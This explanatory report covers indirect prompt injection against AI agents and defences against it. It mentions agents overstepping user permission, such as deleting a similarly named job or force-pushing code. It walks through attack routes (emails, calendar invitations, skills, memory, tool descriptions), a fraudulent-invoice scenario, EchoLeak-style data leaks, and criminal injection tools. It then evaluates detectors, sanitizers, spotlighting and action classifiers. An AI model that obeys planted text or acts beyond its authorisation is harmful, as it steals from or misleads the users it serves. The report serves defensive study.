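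Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation attacks, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers to copy its abilities, often collecting those answers through networks of fraudulent accounts. A single request may look ordinary, so the scale of the collection is a more useful sign of an attack than the content of one message. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the amount of data harvested by 90–99%. This figure does not measure the share of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic detected.

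All of these methods require someone to keep records. Many companies don't want an AI provider to store their conversations, and some use a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps none of them. The provider can still check each exchange as it happens, but can't compare it with earlier sessions. This makes it harder to detect operations like the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which spread its work over many requests.

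In September 2026, Anthropic announced a way to close the gap, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The records needed for monitoring stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, so Anthropic doesn't have to retain them. The company developed the system with more than 100 customers in industries such as banking and healthcare. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November and is meant to catch misuse spread across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes it as a way to detect AI systems that misbehave on their own.

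Storing each customer's records separately may make it harder to recognise an attacker who moves between customers. It should help more when someone uses stolen login details to access a company's account, which Anthropic gives as one reason for monitoring. The thief's requests might look ordinary in isolation but stand out against the company's usual work.

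## How planted instructions reach an agent through tool output

An attacker can plant instructions in text that an agent's tools will later fetch. Banning suspicious accounts or linking their sessions does little against this attack, because the only account involved belongs to the victim.

### Who can write to the agent's context

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists six routes by which outside text reaches an agent: retrieved documents, tool returns, tool descriptions, stored memory, installed skills and messages from other agents. The table below lists web pages and emails separately because different people can put text in each.

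| Route | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, advertisers, and people who post comments, job ads or product listings | While searching or browsing |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit the collection or share a file with the user | When a search returns the document |
| Emails and calendar invitations | Anyone who has the user's address | When it checks the mailbox or calendar |
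| Other tool returns | The company that runs the tool, and anyone whose text the tool passes on | After each call |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | When choosing a tool, before any call |
| Stored memory | The agent itself, often using text it read earlier | In later tasks |
| Installed skills | Whoever published the skill | When a task calls for the skill |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent, and anyone whose text that agent has read | When agents hand over work |

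Some of these routes are more open than users may realise. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 post by the security company Proofpoint, says a calendar invitation can appear in a user's calendar before the user accepts it. An agent that summarises the week's meetings would then read it. Microsoft warns that images, audio and video can also carry instructions if the model accepts them.

Skills are packaged instructions that teach an agent how to do a certain kind of task. The agent is supposed to follow them, so a developer can't simply tell it to treat them as data. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets in open repositories.

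Agents' memory and the messages they exchange can carry planted text far from its source. If the payments assistant saves a note based on a stranger's email, it may read that note weeks later during an unrelated task. By then the text looks like the assistant's own work. Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed that text can spread from agent to agent through prompt files that persist between sessions, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). A one-paragraph warning to the agents nearly stopped the spread.

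### A trusted tool can deliver a stranger's text

The bookkeeper's mailbox tool may be completely reliable. Her company chose the vendor, the connection is encrypted, and the tool returns every email exactly as it arrived, including those from strangers. Encryption and login checks protect the channel, the path from the mailbox to the agent. They can show that nobody altered the text on the way, but not that its author had any right to instruct the agent.

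Weng and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over the agent's reading tool or alters a bill in transit. A secure channel would stop that attacker, but not one who sends an ordinary email.

Limiting an agent to reputable websites would likewise reduce the risk without removing it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched a large archive of the public web and traced about 81% of the planted instructions they found to the sites' own operators. Most of the rest were in material that other people had supplied, such as job postings and marketplace listings. The most visited sites generally had fewer planted instructions, but even among them, job boards and shopping sites had higher rates.

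Tools can also strip out evidence that the text is suspicious. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received its HTML code. Plain text omits, for example, the code showing that a sentence is invisible to human visitors. The models failed to produce a usable answer for a fifth of the HTML pages, mostly because the pages were too long, but those failures can't explain the whole difference, because a more compact format that preserved the page's structure also had a rate of 1.1% and only 3.5% of its runs failed.

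### Attacks outside the user's message and the agent's answer

A filter on the user's message runs before the agent has fetched anything, so it passes the bookkeeper's harmless request and never receives the planted email. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also notes that an injection may work without any direct input from the user, for instance if an assistant processes new mail automatically.

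A filter on the final answer can miss the attack too, because the harm may come from an action that the answer doesn't mention. An agent could send a file to the attacker and then write the bookkeeper an accurate summary. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders, because they would come from the user's own account. An agent can also leak data without sending any of it. If an attacker can observe whether the agent calls a certain tool, they can learn the answer to a yes-or-no question about the data.

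EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a confirmed case. Copilot can search an organisation's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an outsider's email could make Copilot retrieve other internal data and send it out, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack got past several defences, including Microsoft's injection classifier.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks on customers. A June 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), also lists exploitation as "none". EchoLeak therefore shows that a widely used product was vulnerable,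 but not that criminals exploited it.

The same is true of ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it had access to a user's Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers and might have left no trace in the user's browser or their company's monitoring, so a company that relied on those records could have lost data without finding out.

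### An invoice without a tell-tale phrase

Many tests of prompt injection plant text unrelated to the agent's task, which makes it easier to recognise. Weng and colleagues define a kind that is harder to spot, context-aware injection, which the attacker writes to fit the task. Their defence against it is called ARGUS.

Let $q$ be the user's request and $C_t = (c_1, \dots, c_t)$ the runtime context, meaning everything the agent has read so far that can influence its next decision. The agent's next action is

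$$a_t = \pi(q, C_t),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the way the agent chooses. A task is context-dependent if the correct action depends on $C_t$ as well as $q$. The attacker adds a text $p$ to one relevant item $c_j$, which changes the context to

$$\tilde{C}_t = (c_1, \dots, \tilde{c}_j, \dots, c_t), \qquad \tilde{c}_j = c_j \oplus p.$$

The attack succeeds if the next action changes:

$$\tilde{a}_t = \pi(q, \tilde{C}_t) \not\equiv a_t.$$

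The symbol $\equiv$ means that two actions are equivalent for the purposes of the task. For example, two payments that differ only in the wording of the reference would be equivalent, but payments to different people would not.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to prepare the payments that are due. This request is $q$, and one of the emails, $c_j$, is a real supplier's invoice for $1,200. The correct action $a_t$ is a payment of $1,200 to the supplier's account. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox adds a notice that the supplier has changed banks. The assistant then prepares a payment with the same tool, amount and supplier name, but to the attacker's account.

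The altered invoice doesn't mention an AI or include an instruction to disregard earlier ones. A supplier that had really changed banks would send the same notice. If the bookkeeper had typed the amount and account number herself, the task would not depend on context, and a simple comparison with her request would reveal the change. But people delegate such tasks partly to avoid looking up those details.

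The attacker can influence other decisions in the same way. Weng and colleagues describe eight types of attack, which include steering the agent to the wrong tool, making it believe a false condition, and giving it misleading criteria for comparing options. They built a benchmark, AgentLure, with 40 tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, and combined each task with all eight types. Without a defence, an agent based on GPT-4o mini did what the attacker wanted in 28.8% of the 320 cases. The most successful type of attack worked in 55% of its cases.

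The same model did what the attacker wanted in 38.1% of cases on AgentDojo, an older benchmark that uses more generic planted instructions. The tasks differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that agents obey context-aware instructions more often. The main concern is that context-aware instructions are harder to detect. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may resist both kinds of instructions better.

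In an extreme case, the attacker forges the whole invoice. There is then no genuine $c_j$ to restore, and the attacker's account is the only one the agent can find. Weng and colleagues treat this as a data integrity problem and suggest signed records, checks with the issuer and comparison with other records. A human bookkeeper could fall for the same forgery, so it is debatable whether this is still prompt injection or just invoice fraud against an AI agent.

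### What scans of the public web have found

*AI threats in the wild* (Brunner, Liu and Pande, 2026) describes Google's search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2–3 billion web pages. The researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini classify the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

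Google's post doesn't give the initial number of malicious pages, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Most of the injections it describes were pranks or attempts to promote a business, guide AI summaries, or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the user's files. The malicious examples were generally crude, and Google found few signs of the advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

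Khodayari and colleagues give the missing absolute numbers, though for a different search. They checked 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Only 43% of the matches were real injections. Many of the others came from tutorials, documentation or articles about prompt injection, the same kind of text that Google says swamped its early searches.

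Two more sources brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose, and each could have more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
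| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Thousands of these injections come from site owners defending their content, so the total is a poor measure of crime. Copying also inflates the total, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections and one template appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all those affected. If a popular server setting added or removed that template's text, the number of affected hosts could change greatly even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

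The security company Forcepoint sees templates shared across several sites as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Copying from a blog post would also produce shared templates. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Both scans count attempts, and few of these seem likely to succeed. Across all page formats, the 13 models followed the planted instructions in about 1.6% of runs. But the models only had to summarise a page, so the test didn't measure how often an agent with access to email or payments would take a harmful action.

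The scans also undercount planted instructions. They start from known phrases, so they would miss the altered invoice and most other text written to fit its context. They don't cover private mailboxes or most social media, and a site can show its planted text only to AI agents and serve the archive a clean page. Thirteen attempts at data theft on public pages are therefore weak evidence about how often attackers try it by email.

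### Criminal tools and reported attacks

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) and other reports from August 2026 are based on a Proofpoint post about criminal tools sold in underground forums from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. In one example, the planted text was the only malicious content in a PDF, and none of the scanners on the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged the file.

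Advertisements show what sellers think they can sell, but not how many people buy the tools or whether the tools work. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that agents would obey one of the examples. The company had not yet observed large-scale use, and it suspects that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works well.

Other reports describe attackers already using planted text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found live websites with concealed text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. An attacker risks little by targeting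 both, because the email can still fool the person if the assistant ignores it.

Attackers also target security teams' AI tools. A Russia-aligned group put text in a malicious script to disrupt AI-assisted analysis of its code, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). An analysis tool can't avoid hostile text by sticking to trusted sources, because its job is to read files that attackers wrote.

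## Screening tool output before the agent reads it

The program that runs an agent receives each tool result before the model does, so it can inspect, trim, mark, or withhold the result. Screens differ in which of these steps they take and in whether they also receive the user's task.

### Several detectors at one gate

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) calls this kind of checkpoint a tool-result boundary gate. Munirathinam added the name in a July revision of the April 2026 paper, noting that four other research systems had recently built the same thing without a common name. The gate intercepts the raw result and runs several different kinds of detectors on it. It sorts their findings into families of attack, such as data theft or tool misuse, and applies the developer's policy for that family or tool. The policy can block the result, pass it on with a flag, or wrap it as quoted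 material.

Munirathinam's software, prompt-shield, starts with 26 detectors that search for known word patterns. Two more borrow methods from other fields. One, the alignment detector, adapts a technique for comparing protein sequences. It lines a text up with 187 known attack phrases and gives 3 points for an identical word, 2 for a synonym and −1 for an unrelated word or a gap. If a text matches two words of a four-word phrase exactly and the other two by synonym, it scores 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 of a possible 12, or 0.83, which is above the threshold of 0.6. The detector can recognise some reworded attacks this way, but in a separate test it missed all 20 attacks that used synonyms not on its list.

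The style detector looks for signs of a second author. It measures nine features, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, in overlapping windows of 50 tokens, and raises an alarm if neighbouring windows differ sharply. It skips texts of fewer than 100 tokens because they are too short to measure reliably.

| Test material | Word patterns alone | With alignment | With style |
|---|---|---|---|
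| 60 attacks, mostly reworded: caught | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 339 harmless prompts with trigger words: flagged | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| 35 AgentDojo attack tasks: caught | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| 97 AgentDojo harmless tasks: flagged | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| 30 synthetic documents with planted instructions: caught | 24 | 30 | 30 |

The last row overstates how well both new detectors work, because Munirathinam built those documents knowing what the detectors measure. A fairer test used 50 generated business documents, 30 of them with planted instructions in the same tone as the surrounding text. The combined detectors, without prompt-shield's trained classifier, caught 22 of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. The style detector alone caught none of the 30 and flagged two harmless documents, so it apparently caused both false alarms. Every added detector is another possible source of false alarms, and in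 this case the company would have been better off without the style detector.

The combined detectors caught all 18 attempts to steal data, misuse tools or change the agent's role. They caught only 4 of the 12 attempts to override instructions or extract the system prompt, which read more like ordinary requests. On 8,276 attacks from three other collections, word patterns alone caught about 99% of data theft attempts and 92% of explicit overrides, but only about 37% of subtler planted instructions.

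Munirathinam warns that a gate that adds seconds to every call would be unusable in an interactive agent, but doesn't report the delay per call. The test on 50 business documents took less than 13 seconds on ordinary hardware, or at most about a quarter of a second each. At that rate, screening could still add nearly a minute to a turn with 200 tool calls, and the trained classifier would add more.

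A screen can save time on long results by reading only parts of them. *LivePI* (2026) describes a screen that samples several regions, including the beginning, middle and end. This is safer than reading only the opening, but a planted sentence can still fall between the samples.

### Passing on only the data the task needs

A gate has to recognise hostile text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) avoids some of that difficulty by extracting the data the agent needs and discarding the rest. If the payments assistant needs a supplier's email address, for example, this method would discard the comments field in the contact record, where an attacker might have put instructions.

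ParseData starts before the tool runs. A model specifies what data the call should return, in what format, and within what logical limits. For example, a date might have to follow the pattern year-month-day, and an age might have to lie between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, the model uses this specification to extract only the data the agent needs for its next step. A planted instruction usually doesn't fit the format of a date or an email address, so the model doesn't extract it.

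This doesn't work if the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second step, CheckTool, which gives the text to a model and checks whether the model calls a tool in response. If the model calls one, the program either returns an error to the agent or asks the model to remove the passages that triggered the call. Otherwise, the text passes.

They tested the two steps together on AgentDojo with three models. The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack and the success rate of the strongest of three standard attacks.

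| Agent's model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, both steps | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.86% | 48.45% | 26.45% | 0.53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.48% | 28.87% | 22.23% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.51% | 45.36% | 29.82% | 0.11% |

The defence stopped almost all the attacks, but the agents also completed considerably fewer tasks. Qwen3-32B, the best of the three models without a defence, completed barely more than half as many tasks with the defence in place. CheckTool caused much of this loss. Qwen3-32B completed 63.92% of the tasks with parsing alone, but only 42.27% with CheckTool alone. Yu and colleagues found that CheckTool sometimes mistook normal data for a trigger and removed information the agent needed, and that models which reason more made this mistake more often.

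CheckTool is likely to flag harmless text whenever a helpful assistant might reasonably act on it. A supplier's request for a meeting could prompt the assistant to call a calendar tool, and "Please pay this invoice today" could prompt it to make a payment. If the bookkeeper has asked the assistant to pay approved suppliers, the payment request is part of the task, but CheckTool tests the text without her request.

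Giving the parser the full conversation raised Qwen3-32B's completion rate from 63.92% to 72.16% but lowered Llama's from 38.14% to 25.77%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the conversation history distracts weaker models.

Neither step would catch the altered invoice from the supplier's hacked mailbox. The attacker's account number has the right format, the agent needs an account number, and the payment uses the tool the bookkeeper expects. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap, giving the example of a planted email address that redirects a payment. AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attacker can trigger an unauthorised tool, so the low success rates in the table provide little evidence about such cases.

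### Rewriting the result

A screen can also rewrite a result without reducing it to a few fields. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a "sanitizer", a model that reads the tool output and the user's task, then rewrites the output without the suspect instructions. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 57.7% to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 74.1% of tasks, down from 83.0% without the sanitizer. This loss was much smaller than with parsing and CheckTool, though the two studies used different models.

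The researchers examined nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed when given sanitized tool output. In seven, the sanitizer had kept the necessary information and the agent made a mistake anyway. In the other two, the sanitizer had removed something the task needed.

Rewriting takes extra computation because a model has to write out the tool result again. On AgentDojo, running the agent with the sanitizer generated 2.67 times as many tokens as running it undefended. A set of attack runs on banking and Slack tasks took 3,348 seconds with the sanitizer and 8,417 seconds with CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program. These totals don't show how long a user would wait for each call.

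*CausalArmor* (2026) criticises sanitizing every output because of this constant overhead and the risk of blocking too much. It proposes sanitizing only when the agent is about to take a privileged action and untrusted text seems to have influenced that action. However, this lets planted text into the context, so the system has to recognise later when the text becomes dangerous.

The sanitizer's perfect score is also partly due to how simple AgentDojo's attacks are. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues used stronger attacks on the Slack tasks, including some adapted to the defence, 30% succeeded.

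### Adding a warning

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans file contents, web pages, command output and responses from external tools before they enter the context of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the system still passes it on, but adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

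This differs from Anthropic's advice to developers, which is to replace a flagged result with an error or a stripped summary. It makes sense for a coding agent to keep the text, because documentation about prompt injection might well set off the probe, and an error message would be little help to a programmer who asked the agent to read it. With a warning, a false alarm does less harm because the agent can still use the information.

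The disadvantage of a warning is that the agent still reads the planted instruction and has to judge for itself whether to follow it. STREAM's warnings about jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4.1's score on an ordinary exam.

Anthropic doesn't report how many injections the probe catches or how often it raises a false alarm. The error rates in the same article are for the transcript classifier, a separate check on the agent's actions. Anthropic argues that the probe helps because an attacker has to get past both layers, which is plausible but doesn't show how much the probe contributes.

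### Marking all outside text

Microsoft's spotlighting doesn't try to detect an attack. It marks all untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and adds a rule to the system prompt against following anything inside the marked text. Microsoft describes three ways to do this:

- Delimiting puts randomised markers before and after the text.
- Datamarking inserts a special symbol throughout it, for example between words.
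- Encoding converts the whole text into another notation, such as base64, which the model can decode but which looks nothing like the user's message.

Datamarking and encoding address a weakness of role labels, which appear only at the edges of a message. In long tool output, the label may be thousands of words away from a planted sentence, so datamarking puts a marker beside every word. Encoding also changes the text's style, which matters because Ye and colleagues found that models infer a text's role largely from its style. But the model still has to decode the text to use it, and may then follow any instructions in it.

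Three studies tested spotlighting with delimiters and found modest benefits. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' AgentDojo test, spotlighting reduced attack success against GPT-4o from 57.7% to 41.7%. Yu and colleagues measured reductions of 3 to 9 percentage points under the strongest attack. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on shopping, coding and everyday tasks. Attack success fell from 37.8% to 27.6% for GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but rose from 11.9% to 14.9% for Llama 3.3 70B.

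These results are less informative about Microsoft's commercial version, which uses base64 encoding. According to Microsoft's documentation, it is a preview feature and off by default. Encoding makes documents longer, which raises the cost and can push large ones over the input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its answer, which may confuse users.

Prompt Shields, Microsoft's classifier, can run alongside spotlighting. It scans documents in the user's input and in tool responses, and the developer chooses whether a detection blocks the content or only adds an annotation. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested the classifier, including English, Chinese and Spanish. Microsoft warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells developers to do their own testing.

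To deal with false alarms, Microsoft suggests annotating flagged content instead of blocking it, or exempting trusted sources from the scan. Exempting a whole tool is risky, because trusting the mailbox, for example, would also let emails from strangers skip the scan. Even exempting only known suppliers would let through an invoice sent from a supplier's hacked account.

Microsoft classes both spotlighting and Prompt Shields as defences that reduce the likelihood of an attack, and says only defences that rule out an attack by design can offer guarantees. For example, after a researcher showed that planted text could leak data through image links, Microsoft blocked that route. The block works even if the model follows the planted instruction, but data could still leak through routes Microsoft hasn't blocked.

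### Comparing a tool's description with its code

A screen on tool results never receives the tool's description, which the agent reads before it makes any call. The description normally enters the context as trusted guidance, so spotlighting may not cover it either. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, Song, Dai and Tao (2026) check descriptions against the tools' code before the agent uses them.

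The method uses two prompts. The first is for summarising the tool's code with a model, including its inputs, operations, side effects and results. The second is for checking whether the tool's description matches that summary. Suppose a currency converter's description includes an instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The code only multiplies an amount by an exchange rate, so nothing in the summary supports the instruction, and the method classifies the description as injected.

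Song and colleagues tested this on 503 tools, 377 of which had instructions planted in their descriptions. With Qwen3-14B, the method classified 93.8% of the tools correctly. According to the error analysis, it missed 16 of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 15 of the 126 harmless ones. The results table lists slightly different rates than these counts imply, with 3.5% of poisoned tools missed and 12.7% of harmless ones flagged. These error rates are more informative than the accuracy, because flagging every tool would have been 75% accurate.

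Results from the smaller Qwen3-8B show most clearly that comparing a tool's description with its code helps. When the model judged descriptions alone, it caught every poisoned tool but flagged 91.3% of the harmless ones. With the code comparison, it missed 7.4% of the poisoned tools but flagged only 9.5% of the harmless ones. Other models did much worse at the same task. Phi-4 flagged 31% of the harmless tools, and Mistral-7B missed 56.2% of the poisoned ones.

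Most of Qwen3-14B's false alarms were on tools whose descriptions overstated what the code did. Some benchmark tools only simulated their function. Real tools would do this less often, but exaggerated descriptions are not rare in commercial software.

The method requires the source code, which many remote tools don't expose. It also assumes that the attacker has altered only the description. An attacker who writes the whole tool can make the code and description agree. Song and colleagues note that a tool that openly describes its harmful behaviour would count as a match. They suggest repeating the check whenever a definition changes, because a tool can pass at installation and become malicious later.

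### Legitimate instructions in documents

AgentDojo contains few harmless instructions in tool output, so a screen can do well there by removing anything that looks like an instruction. Real documents often contain harmless instructions, such as a note on a checkout page to log in first. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to include such cases. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to read at least one helpful instruction from outside text.

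The ProtectAI detector reduced GPT-4o's completion rate without attacks from 53% to zero. PIGuard reduced it to 10%, although three of AgentDyn's creators had helped design that detector to avoid false alarms. Prompt-Guard-2 caused no loss without attacks, but it reduced the completion rate under attack from 56% to 21%. When it detected an injection, it discarded the whole tool output, including information the agent needed. 27% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 38% without a defence.

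AgentDyn is a hard test because every task depends on a helpful instruction, and the agents were told not to ask the user for confirmation. But even a modest error rate adds up over a long task. If a screen wrongly blocks 5% of harmless results, independently of each other, a task with seven tool results has about a 30% chance of losing at least one. That could explain why a detector with a fairly low false-positive rate on single texts makes an agent almost useless.

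Knowing the user's task should help separate useful instructions from planted ones. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that PIGuard classifies text without considering what a particular agent is supposed to do. DataFilter uses the user's instruction to decide what to strip from outside data, as does the sanitizer by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. The AgentDyn test included neither defence, so the size of the benefit on tasks like AgentDyn's remains unclear.

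### Planted text without an instruction

Knowing the user's task doesn't help a screening tool detect planted text that fits the task. *PIArena* (2026) tested cases in which the attacker wanted the same kind of output as the user, such as an answer to a question, but with false content. Such an attack can consist entirely of disinformation, with no instructions for a defence to detect. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents that search the web and write reports. It cites a study in which perplexity filters, which look for improbable wording, and content safety classifiers caught none of the attacks that worked through meaning alone.

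*PIArena* suggests checking facts against trusted sources. For the altered invoice, the program could compare the account number with the one in the company's supplier list and, if they differ, alert the bookkeeper to phone the supplier. This would catch the fraud without anyone having to decide whether the email contained an injection, and it would work just as well if a human were making the payment.

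### Exposing the screen to the same text

A language model that screens tool output also reads any instructions planted in it, and may follow them. In two of Song and colleagues' tests, planted instructions disrupted the checking model so badly that it failed to return a verdict in the required format. The system could treat such failures as alarms, but an instruction that made the model answer "match" would not cause a formatting failure.

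Developers can limit the damage by giving the sanitizer no tools. If an instruction in an email takes over the sanitizer, the sanitizer can't make a payment directly, though it could still pass the instruction to the agent or change an account number while rewriting the result. Using a different model from the agent's may also help, since the same text is less likely to fool both. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test, attack success stayed close to zero when GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-4o in the sanitizer.

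Injected instructions can't manipulate ordinary code that searches for word patterns, but such code misses most instructions that lack tell-tale words. Claude Code's transcript classifier avoids this manipulation by judging the agent's proposed actions without reading any tool output.

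## Checking proposed actions against the user's request

A check on the agent's actions can test whether the user authorised them, whereas a screen on tool output has to judge whether a text is malicious. Suppose the bookkeeper has asked the payments assistant only to summarise the week's supplier emails, and the assistant requests a payment. The payment goes beyond her request whatever caused it, so the check can block it without recognising an attack. This holds however an attacker words the planted instruction, because stealing money still requires a payment.

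The check is harder if the user has asked the assistant to pay whatever is due. Only the account number in the altered invoice is wrong, and the user's message doesn't contain the right one, so a detector needs evidence from another source. Published detectors differ mainly in how much of this evidence they receive. An attacker who can write to one of these sources may also be able to influence the detector's verdict.

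### The transcript classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In March 2026, Anthropic described auto mode, which hands most approvals to a classifier.

Ordinary code first allows actions with little potential for harm, such as file reads, searches, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Shell commands, web requests, external tool calls, and most other actions go to the transcript classifier, which initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

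The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's prose, so the agent can't persuade the classifier that the user has implicitly agreed to something. It also removes tool output, so a planted instruction can't reach the classifier directly. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to send secret settings to an outside address. The classifier never receives the file, but sending the settings goes against the user's intent whatever prompted it. An attacker's words could still reach the classifier if the agent copied them into a command.

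The classifier's instructions require it to judge an action by its effect, so if the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier must consider what the script does. It must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and skipping review.

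Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user allowed. In one case, a user asked Claude to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The same check applies to injections because it evaluates the action regardless of what caused it.

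### What the second stage gains and loses

The classifier works in two stages, like the cascade that Anthropic uses against questions about weapons. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage is instructed to reason carefully before deciding. To save computation, the second stage reuses the first stage's input and changes only the final instruction.

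| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first stage had caught. At these rates, an agent making 200 harmless calls would have, on average, 17 wrongly blocked with the first stage alone and fewer than one with both.

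The 17% miss rate reflects about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The sample also comes from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

Claude can usually recover from a wrongful block, because it receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user. Originally, it ended the run if no user was available. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, such runs now continue with the action blocked. This also gives a hijacked agent more attempts to get past the check.

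### Weak evidence taken for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier could treat this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, even though the user never mentioned one. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

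According to the current documentation, the user consents to a dangerous action only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch of a force-push. Each approval normally covers one action. Users can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to push any code. But the classifier can lose that instruction when Claude Code shortens the conversation history, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

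Removing tool output from the classifier's input also hides where the details of an action came from. If Claude cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found it in a query or made it up. An altered invoice would cause the same problem, since the bookkeeper mentioned neither the supplier's account number nor the attacker's. Blocking every payment to an account she hasn't named would stop the fraud, but it would also block legitimate payments the assistant is supposed to make.

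Anthropic tested two other sets of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. With only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

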